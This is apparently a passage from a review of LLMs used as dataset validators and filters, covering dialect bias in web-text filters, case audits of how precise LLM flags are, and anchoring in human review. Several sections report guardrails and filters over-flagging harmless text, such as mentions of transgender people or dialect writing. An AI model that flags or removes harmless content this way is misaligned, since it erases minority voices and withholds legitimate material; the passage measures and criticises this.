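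Deletion can improve training data. Ilin and colleagues also removed examples that a model still got badly wrong after repeated training. This raised F1, which combines detection rate and flag precision, from 0.49 to 0.59 on ToxicChat, a test made from real chatbot conversations. F1 also rose on the three other tests, although a measure that covers all possible thresholds fell slightly on two of the four. This step did not use LLM judges, so it only indirectly supports deleting what they flag.

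### Ambiguous items and minority views

A rule that requires models to agree removes ambiguous items most often. The table gives the probability that at least four of five models agree, assuming each model judges independently. These probabilities are calculated from the rule, not measured on BabelSafe.

| Chance that each model calls the item unsafe | Chance that the rule keeps the item |
|---|---|
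| 98% | over 99% |
| 90% | 92% |
| 70% | 56% |
| 50% | 38% |

If a tenth of the items were as ambiguous as those in the last row and the rest were as clear as those in the first, filtering would reduce the ambiguous share from 10% to about 4%. Zhao and colleagues wanted borderline cases and wrote replies close to the limit of what the regulations allow, so their rule probably removed some of the items they most wanted. It may also have made the benchmark easier, as deleting flagged sentence pairs did in Tang and Qu's experiment.

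Dialect, like ambiguity, could cause a filter to remove a review. If three of five models accept "They be forgetting the drinks" and two flag it as unclear, a rule that requires four models to accept a review deletes it.

In practice, models' judgements are not independent, and the validators in the student-code test missed many of the same items. When models make the same mistake, a four-of-five rule keeps the item and gives it the wrong label. Suppose members of a community consider a post with a reclaimed slur harmless, but every model labels it hateful. If the post carried the community's label, Ilin and colleagues' rule would delete it, provided the models were confident. BabelSafe's rule starts without a human label, so it would keep the post as an example of unsafe text. Both rules would lose the community's judgement, but BabelSafe's would also add the opposite judgement to the dataset.

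Zhao and colleagues had ten people annotate each of 80 BabelSafe items per language, and on average their annotations agreed with the models' labels 81.6% of the time. Some of the disagreement may be due to carelessness, but it occurred even though at least four models had agreed on each label. The check covered only items that the rule had kept, so it gives no information about the discarded ones.

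Ilin and colleagues' rules are stricter for items labelled unsafe, deleting them even when the judges' disagreement is hesitant. One of their examples for the self-harm category is "Give me songs for when everything feels pointless and empty." A judge could easily take this for a request for sad music. If most of the judges did, the rule would delete it, leaving fewer veiled signs of distress in the guardrail's training data.

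### African American English in web text

Web text offers better evidence of actual losses. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) studied 12 public text collections, mostly from the web, that developers use to train language models. They used a dialect detector to count the documents in each collection rated most likely to be in African American English (the paper calls it African American Language). The share ranged from 0.007% in RedPajama to 0.18% in its lightly filtered successor, RedPajama-v2.

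Deas and colleagues cite an estimate that speakers of the dialect make up about 10% of Americans. Filtering explains only part of the difference, because many speakers write online in standard English and much web text comes from companies, institutions and other countries.

The share was lowest, at 0.0009%, in FineWeb-Edu, which Deas and colleagues treated as a baseline because it strictly favours educational text. Its builders kept the pages from a larger collection, FineWeb, that scored highly for educational value. In a sample of FineWeb the share was about 0.03%, so pages with the dialect label seem to have survived roughly a thirtieth as often as pages in general. A small model trained on ratings by Llama 3 70B produced the scores, so an LLM's judgement indirectly determined what stayed in a real dataset. But an education filter should drop song lyrics and casual chat in any dialect,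 and the comparison does not show how much of the loss came from that.

### How sixteen filters scored the dialect

Deas and colleagues also ran 16 filters on documents from RedPajama-v2. The detector rated half of the documents at least 80% likely to be in African American English. The other half met the same threshold for White Mainstream English, the researchers' term for the variety associated with White Americans and common on Wikipedia. Judging by average scores, 13 of the 16 filters were more likely to remove the African American English documents.

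Only four of the 16 filters use an LLM's ratings.

| Type of filter | Number | How it scores a document |
|---|---|---|
| LLM ratings | 4 | QuRating and two sizes of AskLLM prompt an LLM to rate quality; the FineWeb-Edu filter imitates an LLM's ratings |
| Small classifiers | 11 | They detect English, toxicity or sexual content, or measure resemblance to text that the builder considers good |
| Word statistics | 1 | It measures how predictable the word sequences are to a simple model trained on Wikipedia |

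Two of the three filters that did not favour White Mainstream English were classifiers trained to recognise Wikipedia-like text, so at least three of the four LLM-based filters must have scored African American English lower. The four LLM-based results are not all independent, because two come from the same method. They are also weaker evidence about current LLM validators than the matched-pair experiments, because the filters all date from 2024, while the experiments tested newer models and changed only the dialect.

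When a filter gives a dialect lower scores on average, how much of that dialect it removes depends on the cutoff the builder chooses. Suppose the scores of African American English and White Mainstream English documents follow the same bell curve, but the African American English average is half a standard deviation lower. A lenient cutoff that keeps 90% of the White Mainstream English documents would keep 78% of the African American English ones. A strict cutoff that keeps 10% of the White Mainstream English documents would keep only about 4% of the African American English ones.

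Deas and colleagues also compared transcribed conversations, tweets and hip-hop lyrics in African American English, and found that 11 of the 16 filters were most likely to keep the conversations. Because such transcripts are rare online, the researchers suggest that the choice of sources may affect the dialect's presence in training data more than the filters do.

### What the dialect detector found

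The detector is often wrong. Three native speakers with a background in linguistics read a sample of the documents it had labelled African American English in C4, a collection Google researchers built from web pages. They found features of the dialect in 45% of the documents to which the detector gave a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, but in 23% of those with a probability above 0.9.

The detector was trained on tweets and relies on individual words, so abbreviations and musicians' names can cause errors. It gave a probability of 0.80 to both a list of rappers and a code file that seems to consist mostly of # signs.

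This is a serious problem for the filter test, which used only documents with a probability of at least 0.8. In C4, the annotators' figures imply that about 30% of such documents contained African American English. If RedPajama-v2 is similar, roughly two thirds of the documents used to represent the dialect in the test did not contain it, and the lower scores some filters gave them may have been correct.

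The errors also make the shares for whole collections uncertain. The detector counted many documents that are not in the dialect, but it probably missed others that contain only a few of the dialect's features.

Much of the text that does contain the dialect poorly reflects how its speakers write. About 12% of the documents the detector picked out in C4 shared a short sequence of words with hip-hop lyrics. The annotators thought that 51% of the C4 texts in which they found dialect features were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Most of those looked machine-written, and the rest included companies' social media posts, such as one that said "Ball out by clicking the link below." Simply loosening a filter might therefore add mostly lyrics, spam and advertising. Adding conversations or other writing by speakers who agreed to share it would probably help more.

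### The C4 word list

C4's builders removed every page that contained any word on a blocklist of mostly sexual terms. According to Deas and colleagues, a 2021 study by Dodge and colleagues found that the blocklist disproportionately removed African American English. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) reports that the same study linked the filtering to a drop in words that refer to groups vulnerable to discrimination.

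Deas and colleagues counted about 365 million documents in C4 with the blocklist applied and 395 million without it. The list therefore removed about 8% of all documents, but 37% of those that the detector labelled African American English. The most common dialect feature in these documents before filtering was the omission of "is" or "are", as in "he running", and it was much rarer afterwards. The blocklist matches only words, not grammar, so this drop must have come from listed words that appeared in the same documents.

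The annotators considered 28.9% of the dialect texts that the list left in C4 inappropriate for a language model to produce. Many of these texts contained swear words that were misspelled or partly hidden by asterisks. The annotators agreed little on what was inappropriate, so the percentage is only a rough guide. An LLM could recognise both the misspellings and harmless uses of listed words.

### Do LLM guardrails do better than the word list?

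*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) compares three LLM guardrails (Llama Guard 3, MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard) with four older filters, including C4's word list, on English web sentences. On Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard each scored about 0.50 with the word list and 0.60 with each other. So these two models, which can read context, agreed with a word list almost as much as with each other. Llama Guard 3 agreed less with the list, at 0.25.

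All three guardrails and the word list flagged sentences that mentioned transgender people more often than sentences that mentioned cisgender people (those who are not transgender).

| System | Cisgender mentions flagged | Transgender mentions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| C4 word list | 48.5% | 76.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5% | 38.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% |

These rates cover only sentences that at least one of the four older filters had already flagged, so they are far higher than the rates for ordinary web text would be. The guardrails usually check chatbot conversations, and Stranisci and colleagues tested what the guardrails would flag rather than what a dataset builder had deleted with them. However, some builders, including SDARE-Bench's, do delete whatever safety models flag.

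Two linguistics students also read 500 of the sentences and decided which they would remove. They would have kept 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged and 88.5% of what the older filters flagged. For example, they would have kept a flagged sentence that described a drag queen character apparently based on the activist Sylvia Rivera.

The students' answers imply that the guardrails' flags had a precision of about 9%. This figure is too low for web text in general, because the sample deliberately included extra sentences on which the systems disagreed. The students also had to weigh the harm of removing a text against the harm of keeping it. People who judged only whether a sentence was toxic would probably have agreed with more of the flags.

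### Why counting deletions does not establish the cause

In the same audit, Llama Guard flagged 96% of sentences that mentioned Central Americans, compared with 26% for other regions. The C4 word list flagged 99% of the same sentences, so nearly all of them contained a listed word, usually a sexual one. Llama Guard's high rate may therefore reflect the sexual content rather than bias against the region. The gap for transgender people may have the same explanation, since the word list flagged those sentences more often too.

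Deas and colleagues' filter test has a similar weakness. Its African American English documents were about a third shorter on average than the others and probably included more lyrics and lists of musicians. A filter that ignored dialect could still have scored them lower for these reasons.

Matched-pair experiments can separate these causes, but they cannot show how much text a filter removes from a real dataset, because that depends on the dataset's contents and the builder's cutoff. Counts like those for C4 measure the amount removed. Together, the two kinds of evidence make it likely that dialect itself causes some of the removals, but they don't show what share.

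A dataset builder could estimate the share of documents deleted because of their dialect by rewriting a sample of them in standard English, without changing their content, and running the filter again at the same cutoff. People who know the dialect could read the originals to find out how many were sound. Both checks require the deleted documents. Researchers could measure the effect of C4's word list only because there is a version of the dataset that was not filtered with it. If builders mark flagged items instead of deleting them, researchers can make the same comparison for other datasets, and builders can still send the items to human reviewers.

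## Case reports of datasets checked by LLM flags and human review

The strongest argument for LLM validators is that they help people spend limited time on the items most likely to be wrong. Even a weak validator, such as the one in the first column of the 1,000-item example, can do this. It flagged 56 items, 19 of them defective. A reviewer with time for only 56 items would find those 19 by reading the flagged items, but would expect to find about four in 56 chosen at random.

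In *ACT as Human*, Lin, Shi and colleagues (2025) built a pipeline in which one model labels all the data, a second estimates the probability that each label is wrong, and people correct as many labels as the budget allows. On most of the image and text datasets they tried, models trained on the resulting labels performed within 2% of models trained entirely on human labels, with up to 90% less human work. The experiments used the datasets' existing human labels as the reviewers' answers, which assumes that reviewers make no mistakes.

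### Experts relabel what the models contradict

Nahum and colleagues used human expert reviewers and took 160 examples from each of four datasets that label whether a generated text is consistent with a source text. In one example, the source text described Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee for president in 2016, and the generated text was "She is the nominee in 2016." The original label was "inconsistent". An ensemble of four models and four prompts chose "consistent" with 98% confidence, and the experts agreed with the ensemble.

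The experts, two of the paper's authors, relabelled every example where the ensemble contradicted the original label, regardless of the ensemble's confidence. They saw the examples in random order, without the original label or the models' answer. They agreed with each other on 76% of examples at first and 93% after discussion. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Dataset | Labels the ensemble contradicted | Labels the experts found wrong | Flag precision |
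|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM (summaries) | 63 | 27 | 43% |
| BEGIN (dialogue) | 55 | 34 | 62% |
| VitaminC (fact-checking) | 28 | 13 | 46% |
| PAWS (paraphrases) | 36 | 10 | 28% |

Of the 182 contradicted labels, 84 (46%) were wrong, so deleting all 182 examples would have removed 98 with correct labels. Precision exceeded two thirds only where the ensemble's confidence was above 95%, so it must have been below 46% for the rest. Sending only the most confident flags to experts saves them a lot of reading but leaves some errors in the dataset.

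Correcting the labels changed how well the models appeared to perform. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 73% to 83%, and it moved from third to first in a ranking of nine models. DeBERTa-v3, a small model trained for the task, fell from second to eighth. These changes are probably exaggerated, because the experts relabelled only examples where the ensemble disagreed with the label. Every correction therefore moved a label towards the ensemble's answer, and GPT-4 was part of the ensemble. GPT-4o was not, yet its accuracy rose by a similar amount, so GPT-4's role in choosing which labels to check doesn't fully explain the improvement. But similar models share many errors, and where the ensemble and the original label were both wrong in the same way, models that gave the same wrong answer were still marked correct.

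Nahum and colleagues found that deleting or switching the training labels that LLMs most confidently contradicted, without expert review, improved a trained model by up to 4%. Doing the same to random examples did not help. Automatically deleting flagged examples can therefore be worthwhile for training data with this many errors, even though some of the deleted labels are correct.

### Reading the most suspicious items first

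Brunello and colleagues had two people check every item in their samples of the logic datasets FOLIO and MALLS. They found wrong formulas in 117 of 275 FOLIO items and 42 of 100 MALLS items. They then used the results of these checks to test how much work a validator could have saved. The best validator, Gemma 4 31B, rewrote the formulas it did not accept. A simulated reviewer then worked through the items, starting with those whose verdict was unusable or "?", then those marked "no", and finally those marked "yes".

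Accuracy reached 90% after the simulated reviewer checked 20% of the FOLIO items and 5% of the MALLS items. If the reviewer had checked the original items in random order, reaching 90% would have required checking about 76% of the items in each dataset. However, the model did much of the correcting. MALLS started at 58% accuracy, and checking five of 100 items can fix at most five formulas, so the model's rewrites must already have raised accuracy to at least 85%. The simulated reviewer also corrected every error it reached, which real reviewers would not.

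Gemma passed about half of the items, and more than 97% of those were correct. This is far better than in the student-code test, where most validators missed most of the defects, so a dataset builder could have left the passed items unread and missed few errors. Brunello and colleagues advise testing this on a small checked sample before relying on it for another dataset. They also ran the pipeline on 213 formulas that were already correct, and the rewrites introduced errors into up to 5% of them. If defects are rare, letting the model rewrite what it rejects can introduce more errors than it fixes.

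### When experts can check only a few flags

In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2026) audited MedCalc-Bench, which tests whether models can calculate medical risk scores from patient notes. GPT-4 had extracted the facts used to produce the benchmark's labels. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, checked each of the 1,047 test labels five times, and a label was flagged if at least four checks found an error. This process flagged 279 labels (26.6%). One flagged label included a correction for high blood sugar, although the patient's blood sugar was low.

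A physician chose seven of the 279 flagged items from his own specialty and agreed with all seven flags. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because he could see the model's criticism while reviewing, and seven out of seven is compatible with a true precision as low as 59%.

A separate set of Gemini runs then recalculated the scores without seeing the original labels. Three physicians worked out their own answers to 50 of the cases where the old and new labels differed most, without seeing either label. The original label matched the physician's answer in 10 cases and the recalculated label in 37, so 40 of these 50 highly suspicious labels were wrong, as were 13 of Gemini's replacements. The team used the physicians' answers for these 50 cases and mostly kept Gemini's for the rest, so physicians examined little more than 5% of the benchmark.

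The recalculated labels still seem to be a large improvement. Ye and colleagues trained one copy of a small model on the recalculated labels and another on the originals. Scored against the physicians' 50 answers, the first copy averaged 51.9% accuracy and the second 38.4%. The gap would be smaller on typical items, since these 50 were chosen for disagreement.

Gemini's five runs disagreed on 160 items, and Ye and colleagues left these out of the physicians' queue, although they suspect that many of the labels are wrong. Brunello and colleagues put uncertain items first, which seems better when the aim is to find errors.

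### Flags from patterns in test results

Flags can come from statistics on models' answers instead of from a model that reviews each item. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) looked for suspicious questions in nine benchmarks by examining which models had answered them correctly. They assumed that a model of ability *θ* answers a question of difficulty *z* correctly with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *z*)). This probability rises with ability for every question, so a model that gets one question right should be more likely to get any other right. If a question correlates negatively with the rest, better models tend to fail it, and the answer key may be wrong.

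Reviewers, usually specialists in the subject, checked the 50 most suspicious questions from each benchmark. In the benchmark with the highest precision, 42 of the 50 (84%) were flawed. In GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the reviewer found 16 flawed questions that an earlier revision had missed. The method can flag a sound question because it tests a different skill from the others, which is one reason to leave the decision to a person.

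A native speaker reviewed the Thai exam questions and found many whose answers depended on cultural norms or ambiguous wording. In its account of the audit, Stanford AI Lab notes that non-native speakers often can't see such problems, even with translation tools.

One flagged item in AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark, asked for a story about a scheming "South Asian bird tech entrepreneur", using "bird" as slang for a woman. Models that took the word literally wrote about birds and scored better because their stories contained no stereotype of a woman. The audit classed the question as ambiguous. Deleting every such question would remove the slang from the benchmark, but changing the grading might fix the problem and keep the slang.

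Truong and colleagues also tested an LLM as a first reviewer, with an expert checking its output. They gave OpenAI's o1 each question, the official answer and several models' responses, and asked for a verdict, a category of flaw and a short reason. In a test on the first 100 GSM8K questions, people found about 30 flawed, but in 28 cases the fault was in the grading software, which could reject "15.0" when the key was "15". The test is therefore weak evidence of how well o1 finds wrong answer keys. The paper reports a precision of 98%, but with about 30 flawed questions, a single false flag would lower precision to 97%. The figure may instead be the share of all 100 questions that o1 judged correctly.

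### Flags that agree with each other

The most complete audit of flags covers medical answers rather than a dataset, but the validator's task was the same. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) had GPT-5.4 answer 160 questions about heart disease in three separate runs. GPT-4.1 mini then checked each claim against European guidelines, using four methods to find the relevant passage. The researchers examined all 606 claims it flagged.

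| What the researchers found | Flags |
|---|---|
| The claim contradicted the guideline | 284 |
| The claim agreed with the guideline, and the validator was wrong | 235 |
| Another source supported the claim, and the guideline did not contradict it | 50 |
| The claim followed a different edition of the guideline | 37 |

Flag precision was 47%, or 53% if the criteria also rule out claims from other editions. Many flags concerned the same claims, and counting each claim once leaves 160 claims, of which 59 (37%) were real errors. An internist checked every claim that the researchers had provisionally called an error and overruled them on three.

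Claims flagged in all four searches were wrong 56% of the time, compared with 35% for those flagged in three, 23% in two and 26% in only one. Agreement between searches is therefore a reasonable way to order the review queue, but a poor reason to drop items from it, because 13 of the 59 real errors were flagged in only one search.

Asking a stronger model to confirm the flags only partly solved the problem. GPT-5.4 upheld 234 of the 284 correct flags, but also 113 of the 235 incorrect ones. The pipeline had rewritten the flagged claims automatically, introducing new errors into 15 of the 75 distinct claims that the validator had wrongly flagged. A person checking each flag before the rewrite could have prevented these errors.

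### How the cases compare

| Case | What was flagged | Who reviewed it | All flags reviewed? | Flag precision | Passed items sampled? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nahum and colleagues | 182 labels that the ensemble contradicted | Two authors, blind | Yes | 46% | No |
| Brunello and colleagues | Formulas marked "no" or "?" | Two people; the queue was simulated | Yes | About 80% (inferred) | Yes, all of them |
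| Ye and colleagues, first check | 279 clinical labels | One physician | No, seven | 7 of 7 | No |
| Ye and colleagues, recalculation | Labels that differed from the new ones | Three physicians, blind | No, 50 of the most divergent | 80% | No |
| Truong and colleagues, statistics | Questions with unusual results | Mostly subject specialists | No, the top 50 per benchmark | Up to 84% | Only GSM8K, through earlier labels |
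| Truong and colleagues, LLM reader | GSM8K questions | Human inspectors | Yes | 98% as reported | Yes, all of them |
| Masimov and colleagues | 606 medical claims | The researchers and an internist | Yes | 47% | Yes, 100, blind |

Precision was just under half in the two cases where people examined every flag on ordinary text. Most of the higher figures come from the top of a ranked list or from data with very many errors. A builder who reviews every flag will probably find a larger share of false alarms than in those cases, especially if defects are rare. Teams are also more likely to publish an audit that found many errors, so these cases may overstate how well validators usually perform.

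### Errors among the items that passed

Three of these five teams had human verdicts on at least some of the items that passed. Masimov and colleagues gave 100 accepted claims to the internist, who judged them without seeing the models' verdicts and found five wrong. The team had deliberately included 11 claims that GPT-5.4 had disputed, and three of the five errors were among them. After adjusting for this selection, they estimated that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong (95% confidence interval 0.7% to 6.7%).

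The validator had accepted 14,274 claims, so an error rate of 3.2% means that about 450 of them were wrong, more than the 284 errors it caught. This implies a detection rate of 39%, with an interval of 23% to 75%. Three of the 11 disputed claims were wrong, compared with two of the 89 others, which suggests that a builder with time to read a few passed items should include those on which a second model disagrees.

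Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, report a similar contrast for a statistical method. GPT-5.4 judged that 81% of the 874 items the method flagged were mislabelled or had no clear answer, compared with 3% of the unflagged items. These figures therefore measure agreement between automated methods. If GPT-5.4's judgements are correct, the roughly 18,300 unflagged items still include about 550 faulty ones, not far below the 710 or so among the flagged items.

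Failing to review the items that LLMs pass does the most damage when the flags decide what enters the dataset. For *AICompanionBench*, Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma (2026) collected 43,851 conversations with Replika, a companion chatbot, from Reddit. Six LLMs screened them in two stages, and one author read the 2,295 conversations that at least four of the models had labelled unsafe. Nobody reviewed the conversations that the models had passed. The benchmark is meant to test how well LLMs recognise unsafe conversations, but it contains none that most of the six models missed. The annotator also revised the labels while seeing the predictions of 20 models, which may have moved the labels closer to the models' answers. The best model's accuracy of about 85% is therefore a poor guide to how many unsafe conversations it would miss.

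### Full review and datasets about minority groups

Some dataset builders have people review every item rather than only those a model flags. For *Delulu* (2026), a benchmark of invented code, three experts reviewed all 1,957 items that had passed automated tests. They rejected six and edited 207, together 11% of the total. The stated purpose was to remove label errors and the bias of the model that generated the items.

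Builders of datasets about stigmatised groups have also chosen to review every entry. *AfriStereo* (2025) collected stereotypes about African groups from community members and used an LLM to add more. Team members who knew the cultures reviewed all the entries. The LLM's additions were often more specific than the originals, such as a claim about how Wolof women treat their husbands. A reviewer from elsewhere would struggle to tell whether people hold such a stereotype or the model made it up.

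In *Tracing Stereotypes in Pre-trained Transformers* (2026), GPT-4o mini proposed which group and stereotype a sentence expressed and gave a reason. People reviewed every proposal and corrected or discarded those that did not fit the sentence, in effect checking for hallucination. In *WarBias* (2026), a dataset of stereotypes about displaced people and veterans, two independent reviewers must agree on each item, and a third joins if they disagree or someone flags it. Reviewers accepted the sentences as written in 96.2% of their verdicts.

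These projects show that full review is practical for small datasets on sensitive subjects. They are weaker evidence that builders choose full review because they distrust LLM validators. *AfriStereo* gives reliability and cultural validity as its aims, and the LLMs in these projects wrote or proposed material instead of validating it. The explicit concern about a model's bias comes from *Delulu*, which is about code.

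In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), software produced 3,128 flags for stereotypes in medical LLMs' explanations, but no clinician confirmed them. Of these flags, 62% were in a catch-all category. The paper recommends using such flags to decide what people should review first.

### Sampled review

Larger projects often review a sample. *Blind Refusal* (2026), which built a set of scenarios about unjust rules, had two people check 100 pilot cases, and each reviewer passed about 84%. The project used their comments to write an automated filter, then had people check 200 of the cases that went through it, and 98% passed. That result is compatible with a defect rate between about 0.5% and 5%, or roughly 7 to 65 of the 1,290 cases in the full dataset. Reviewing a sample can show that a dataset is good enough, but it fixes only the defects in that sample.

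In the same project, reviewers checked a sample of the LLM judge's verdicts. The judge flagged harm too often, but the reviewers agreed with every sampled verdict of no harm. Reviewing only the flagged items makes sense for a judge with that pattern of errors, but the builders could identify the pattern only by also checking items the judge had passed.

Random samples may include too few items about a small group. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) dealt with this by drawing its 5% sample separately from each subject area and user attribute. But the sample had only 198 answers, which leaves few for any one combination of subject area and attribute.

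Lin and colleagues describe a compromise between reviewing the items with the highest estimated probability of error and sampling at random. Each item's chance of review is proportional to its estimate. Suppose the budget covers 10% of a dataset and the average estimate is also 10%. An item with an estimate of 50% then has a 50% chance of review, and one with an estimate of 2% has a 2% chance. Reviewers will therefore see some items with low estimates, and because the chances are known, the builder can use the results to estimate the remaining errors.

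### Screening the people who label the data

Researchers can also use LLM output as evidence against an annotator. For *Auto-Features*, the corpus of car listings, more than 40 students linked phrases such as "Alarm" to features in a manufacturer's catalogue, earning credits they could use towards coursework. Gemini 3.6 Flash redid all 5,440 of their decisions, and the researchers scored each of 44 annotator identities against the model and, where possible, against other students.

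The researchers had decided in advance to flag only annotators who agreed poorly with both the LLM and other students. Few students had labelled the same items, so the rule flagged nobody. The researchers then removed two identities because of poor agreement with the LLM alone. Cohen's kappa with the LLM was 0.03 over six records for one and 0.23 over 24 for the other, while pairs of students averaged 0.64.

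People reviewed all 30 records before the removal and found that both annotators had misunderstood the task. They had habitually matched unrelated features, such as "Alarm" with a power socket and a leather steering wheel. The removal looks right on this evidence, but it went against the researchers' own rule, and they replaced the 30 records with the LLM's answers. Agreement between the remaining annotators and the LLM rose slightly afterwards, but this doesn't independently confirm the decision, because the LLM had picked out the two annotators who disagreed with it most.

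The LLM was not always the better annotator. The researchers audited 60 disagreements between the human labels and a model trained on Gemini's labels. About a third came from errors in the human labels, and many of the others came from the model's mistakes.

On a paid platform, a similar decision can cost a worker wages and future jobs, and many of the workers affected would be careful ones. Suppose 20 of 1,000 workers are careless, and a screen catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the others. It would flag 18 careless workers and 49 careful ones. A worker who understands a dialect that the LLM misreads would be especially at risk, because their correct labels would count as disagreement with the LLM.

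A fairer process needs evidence that doesn't depend on the LLM. Nahum and colleagues asked crowd workers to explain each label, and people read the submissions before rejecting any. A builder can also compare the worker's labels with those of others who know the same dialect, and let the worker answer the complaint before withholding pay. If an honest mistake makes the labels unusable, the builder can leave them out of the dataset and still pay for the work.

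## Experiments on the people who review LLM output

Human review can correct a validator only if the reviewers form their own judgement. People tend to stay close to the first plausible answer they see, which psychologists call anchoring, so a reviewer who sees the model's verdict first may repeat it.

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured this effect with 410 crowd workers and more than 7,000 annotations, after registering their hypotheses. The main part of the experiment used 200 excerpts from group conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination. Five annotators labelled each excerpt by ticking whichever of 20 themes applied, such as "Mistrust or Skepticism". A theme normally counted as the crowd's label if at least three annotators chose it.

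The control group saw no suggestions. Three other groups saw the themes GPT-4 had chosen. One saw them as a list of suggested tags, another saw the same list with a note that it came from AI, and the third saw them already highlighted in the answer form. The table shows what share of GPT-4's themes the crowd also chose.

| Annotators who had to agree | No suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
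| 3 of 5 | 40% | 81% to 87% |
| 4 of 5 | 24% | 56% to 65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28% to 38% |

The 38% result came from highlighting the themes in advance. The three displays gave similar results at the usual threshold of three, so telling people the tags came from AI offered little protection.

Annotators took longer with the suggestions, averaging 66 to 79 seconds per excerpt compared with 54 seconds without them, though the assisted groups also had to rate the suggestions. The assisted annotators felt more confident and thought they understood the community better, but did no better on questions that checked their understanding of the task.

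The suggestions also made GPT-4 look much more accurate. Its average F1 score was 0.47 against the control group's labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions as text, although GPT-4's labels were the same in both comparisons. A builder who tests a validator against labels from reviewers who saw its verdicts could overestimate its accuracy in the same way.

The theme "Basing decisions on data" covered people who considered research or evidence when deciding about vaccination. The control group assigned it to 4 of the 200 excerpts, while annotators who saw GPT-4's list assigned it to 19. It rose from the rarest of three personal motivations to joint second, which could change what a health department concluded about the community.

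Some of the extra labels may have been correct. Unaided annotators can easily overlook a theme when there are 20 to consider, and the experiment had no expert labels to check against. But GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 agreed with each other more than either agreed with the control group, which suggests that the models used different criteria from people for some themes.

### From suggested themes to flags

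Schroeder and colleagues gave suggested themes, not warnings of defects, to crowd workers, and they did not test experts or members of the communities concerned. A reviewer might be more careful about upholding a flag, since that could mean deleting someone's work, but a warning might also lead the reviewer to look for a fault. The experiment shows that reviewers can adopt a model's judgement, but it does not measure how often they would uphold a false flag.

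Studies of machine translation come closer, because their reviewers see words already marked as errors. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) had professional translators edit such marks without knowing where they came from. In one document for each language pair, the researchers added false marks to words that none of three earlier annotators had considered wrong.

| What happened to the false marks | Chinese to English | English to German |
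|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 82.3% | 70.8% |
| Changed | 4.9% | 4.4% |
| Kept unchanged | 12.8% | 24.8% |

Reviewers differed widely around these averages. The median translator kept 8.8% of the false marks in Chinese to English and 13.5% in English to German, but one kept 78.8%. The false marks were on random words. An LLM's false flags are probably more plausible, so reviewers might accept more of them.

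The translators still benefited from real automatic marks. They deleted about a quarter of them and marked many errors that the systems had missed. Their results then agreed better with those of other translators who had reviewed human marks, which Riley and colleagues take as a sign of higher quality. However, these translators could mark errors anywhere in the text, unlike a reviewer who sees only flagged items.

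In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan, 2024), professional translators marked 0.45 errors per segment on their own and 1.63 when they started from GPT-4's marks. GPT-4 alone marked 1.51. When GPT-4 marked a single error in a segment, the translators removed that mark 28% of the time. The researchers also garbled some translations and left these errors unmarked. Translators noticed 71% of them when they had GPT-4's marks and 56% when they didn't, so the marks did not seem to distract them from other errors.

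Zouhar and colleagues conclude that the translators relied only slightly too much on the AI. But their garbled passages could show only whether translators missed unmarked errors, not whether they accepted false marks. The threefold rise in marked errors could come from real errors that unaided translators overlooked, from anchoring on the AI's marks, or from both.

### What makes reviewers accept an answer

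Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested several influences on reviewers in a preregistered experiment with 2,784 crowd workers. Each worker saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table had a value below it "according to the AI", and the worker had to mark it as correct or incorrect. The researchers had chosen the values and planted errors in some.

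Workers caught about 82% of errors such as swapped digits and 77% of values taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors they could not recognise without applying the task's definitions. In another table, a correct value looked wrong to anyone who did not know a technical distinction, and only 21% of workers accepted it. Dataset reviewers also have to apply the dataset's criteria, so they probably need training and practice examples, particularly for criteria that conflict with everyday usage.

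Half of the workers had to supply the right value whenever they marked one as incorrect. They accepted more wrong values than the other workers but rejected fewer correct ones, so overall accuracy hardly changed (68% against 66%). By analogy, a form that requires a written explanation only for overturning a flag may lead reviewers to uphold more false flags. Requiring equal work for either decision would avoid this, although the experiment did not test it.

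Workers who were sceptical of AI caught more of its errors, but they also rejected more of its correct values. Reviewers who are equally sceptical of flags might restore more sound items, but also more defective ones. Offering a bonus to the most accurate 10% of workers made no meaningful difference, nor did showing workers three wrong or three correct values at the start.

### A procedure for reviewing flags

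These experiments and others suggest the procedure below. None of them tested the whole procedure, or any one step, on flagged dataset items.

| Step | Closest test |
|---|---|
| The reviewer judges each item before seeing the verdict | Veterinary radiologists reading X-rays |
| The queue mixes passed items with flagged ones | Untested as a way to reduce anchoring |
| The reviewer sees the model's reasons late or not at all | Crowd workers checking facts |
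| At least two people review each item separately | Crowd workers checking facts |
| The builder records every answer and disagreement | Untested as a way to improve a dataset |
| Some reviewers know the language variety or belong to the group concerned | Annotators who saw no LLM verdict |

### Judging before seeing the verdict

In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists looked for abnormalities in X-rays with an AI tool's help. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's findings were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, and less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. Blind review therefore protects against false flags but may lead reviewers to dismiss some correct ones. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) describes the same trade-off in its summary of earlier studies.

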